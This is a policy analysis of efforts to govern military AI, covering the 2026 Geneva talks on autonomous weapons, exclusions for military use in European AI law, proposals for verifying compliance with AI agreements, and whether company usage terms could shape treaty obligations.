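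The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4. The Dutch chair described the agreed elements as "a monumental result", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week. Austria's delegate was less pleased, saying that a few countries had forced important deletions and other changes at the last minute, but that the remaining common ground was still no small achievement.

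Much of the disagreement was over human control. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* reported that the United States and Russia favoured national guidelines over binding international rules, and that Washington wanted flexibility on human judgment. Russia told the September meeting that each state should choose its own forms of control. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said the wording on control and judgment created no new legal standard. States that accept the same wording can therefore still disagree about whether a particular weapon is allowed.

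The review conference in November was supposed to decide what came next. The ICRC had called for binding rules within a year and, in a working paper for the experts' last session, recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly (ICRC, 2026). Reuters had already reported at the start of the week that the United States and Russia would probably oppose negotiations on binding rules (Le Poidevin, 2026, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*).

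Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026) recounts that Russia could block formal negotiations all week because the convention works by consensus. Delegates met informally to get round the veto. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States proposed five more years of discussion on optional guidelines. EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

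*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft changed on the last night of the talks. Most states had earlier backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The experts will report back in 2028 on an instrument that may or may not be binding.

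Supporters of the compromise can argue that it keeps the major military powers in the negotiations. A treaty among willing states could be stricter and agreed sooner, but Russia and the United States would probably not join. For at least two years, there will be no binding international definition or limit specific to autonomous weapons, although the ordinary law of war still applies to them.

### Agreements that leave out military AI

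The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, deals directly with armed forces. Its supporters, more than 50 states by late 2024, agree that militaries should test their systems, put senior officials in charge of high-consequence uses and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. China and Russia had not joined. The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors, so it is mainly useful as a description of good practice.

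Binding international rules on AI mostly exclude military use. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", even when a private company supplies them. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in 2024, does not cover national defence. It also lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, provided they respect international law and democratic institutions.

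A targeting system that Mistral built solely for the French army would therefore fall outside both agreements. Other laws, including the law of war, would still apply, but neither agreement would give an outside regulator a reason to inspect the system. European governments kept these powers for themselves, which suggests that they, like the American and Russian governments, are reluctant to accept outside limits on military AI.

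### What the verification proposals could check

Researchers have proposed many ways to check compliance with agreements on AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals, and one source lists up to a hundred policies. Most of this work concerns where AI chips are and which models people train or run on them. Compliance with a use clause also depends on who is using the model and why.

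Under the scheme Baker and colleagues propose, a state would have to declare how it had used its large AI clusters and show inspectors that the declared models and outputs were genuine and met the rules. It would also have to show that its known data centres had done no undeclared work and that it had no hidden ones. The evidence would come from six largely independent layers: security features inside chips, network taps that copy the data passing between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

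Some of this could help verify compliance with use clauses. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could write a rule on safeguards as a rule about data, such as a requirement to filter certain inputs and check outputs. An inspector with reliable records could then confirm that a developer's CBRN classifier had been running. Baker and colleagues also mention limits on models specialised for military purposes, which inspectors might check by looking for weapons data in training.

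But the study covers only large-scale computing, which it defines as thousands of advanced chips running for months. Military use can be much smaller. A model that reads 100,000 tokens (about 75,000 words) on each of 1,000 possible targets a day would process 100 million tokens a day, or about 1,160 a second, which a few servers could handle. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such small deployments could fall within the sensors' margin of error, though chip features and network taps might still detect them.

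*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect evidence about everything that enters and leaves a cluster when the two sides don't trust each other's processors. That could help show whether a state had left prompts out of its logs, but it would not show what an officer did with an answer.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a simpler check that compares a buyer's declared use of computing with its line of business. A shoe company with thousands of AI chips would attract attention. But an army's business is military, so the comparison can't separate permitted from forbidden military work.

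Arms control inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty used neutron readings to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. They argue that AI has no comparable test that experts on all sides would accept. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, but not yet well enough to prove that it will behave safely.

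States can monitor each other from a distance. During the Cold War, Soviet objections to on-site inspections delayed arms control, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, seismographs and other intelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) borrows one of those treaties' language forbidding each side to interfere with the other's monitoring. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not the terms of a contract or whether a person approved a target.

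A whistleblower inside the military could supply the missing evidence, such as that officers approve target lists in bulk. A programme for receiving such reports needs no new technology. But an officer who gave secret targeting records to a foreign inspector would probably face prosecution, so the treaty would have to require states to protect whistleblowers, and few militaries would agree to that.

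*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers inspections of military production sites and estimates that they could be ready in two to four years. It lists lack of political will and loss of privacy as the main barriers. These inspections are meant to find especially powerful new weapons, but to check a rule on human approval, inspectors would have to watch commanders at work or study records of real operations. Armies guard both even more closely than production sites.

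| Method | What it could show about a use clause | What a military would have to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Test requests to a public service | Whether ordinary customers can get forbidden help | Nothing |
| Satellites and other remote monitoring | Where large data centres are | No interference with the monitoring |
| Checks of declared use against business | Little, because an army's business is military | Disclosure of who uses the computing and for what |
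| Records of cluster inputs and outputs | Whether the declared logs are complete | Monitoring equipment at its data centres |
| Chip security features and network taps | Which models ran and on what data | Equipment that a rival also trusts |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Who ordered a task and why | Staff who may discuss secret work |
| Inspection of operations | Whether a person really reviewed each target | Access to headquarters or combat records |

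Ansari's ratings support this division. Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms rely on technology already in commercial use, but they count as ready only if the operator cooperates and users have limited ability. None was rated adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgment, though a second person checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

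Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can make a state's refusal to cooperate a violation in itself, and nuclear inspectors already treat refusal as a sign that the state has something to hide. This helps only if states accept inspections in the first place.

### Company terms as a source of definitions and practice

The best argument for basing treaty obligations on company terms is that the terms already exist and companies have tested them on real users. Treaty negotiators could learn from Anthropic's cases which requests reveal a weapons project and which look like ordinary research. OpenAI's Pentagon contract expressly addresses personal data bought from commercial sources, an issue that a general ban on "mass surveillance" might miss. Companies can also revise a bad definition within weeks, while diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

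A clause that a government has signed carries more weight than one a company has published. A company's conduct doesn't itself create customary international law, which comes from what states do and accept as law. A state's repeated acceptance of similar limits could be some evidence of a customary rule, but the evidence would be weak here because the Pentagon has insisted that its suppliers may not impose limits beyond those in the law.

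For autonomous weapons, negotiators have less to learn from the companies. The December 2025 draft already mentioned limits on targets, duration and area, seven months before OpenAI used similar ideas in its Principles for National Security Partnerships. States have the language they need for a definition, but some don't want it to be binding.

Critics of relying on company terms argue that it distracts from lawmaking. A government can cite a supplier's red lines as reassurance and put off legislation, even though the two parties can change the contract in private. Legislators may also debate which company has the better clause instead of what the state may do.

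The history of private security gives this objection some support. While the Montreux Document and the companies' code were being written, a UN working group drafted a binding convention on private military companies, but states have not adopted it. The voluntary rules may have reduced some of the pressure on governments to do so. But several powerful states opposed a convention anyway, and without the code their contractors might have had no common standard.

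The distraction argument is much weaker for CBRN weapons, where a law would require all developers to do what responsible ones already do. For military use, company terms help legislators most when the public can read them. States that won't accept inspections could still exchange the use clauses in their AI contracts, with secret details removed. Fujimoto and Benz describe Cold War confidence-building measures, which relied on openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. An exchange of clauses could serve the same purpose. Each government would know what the others had told their suppliers they would not do, though not whether they followed the clauses.
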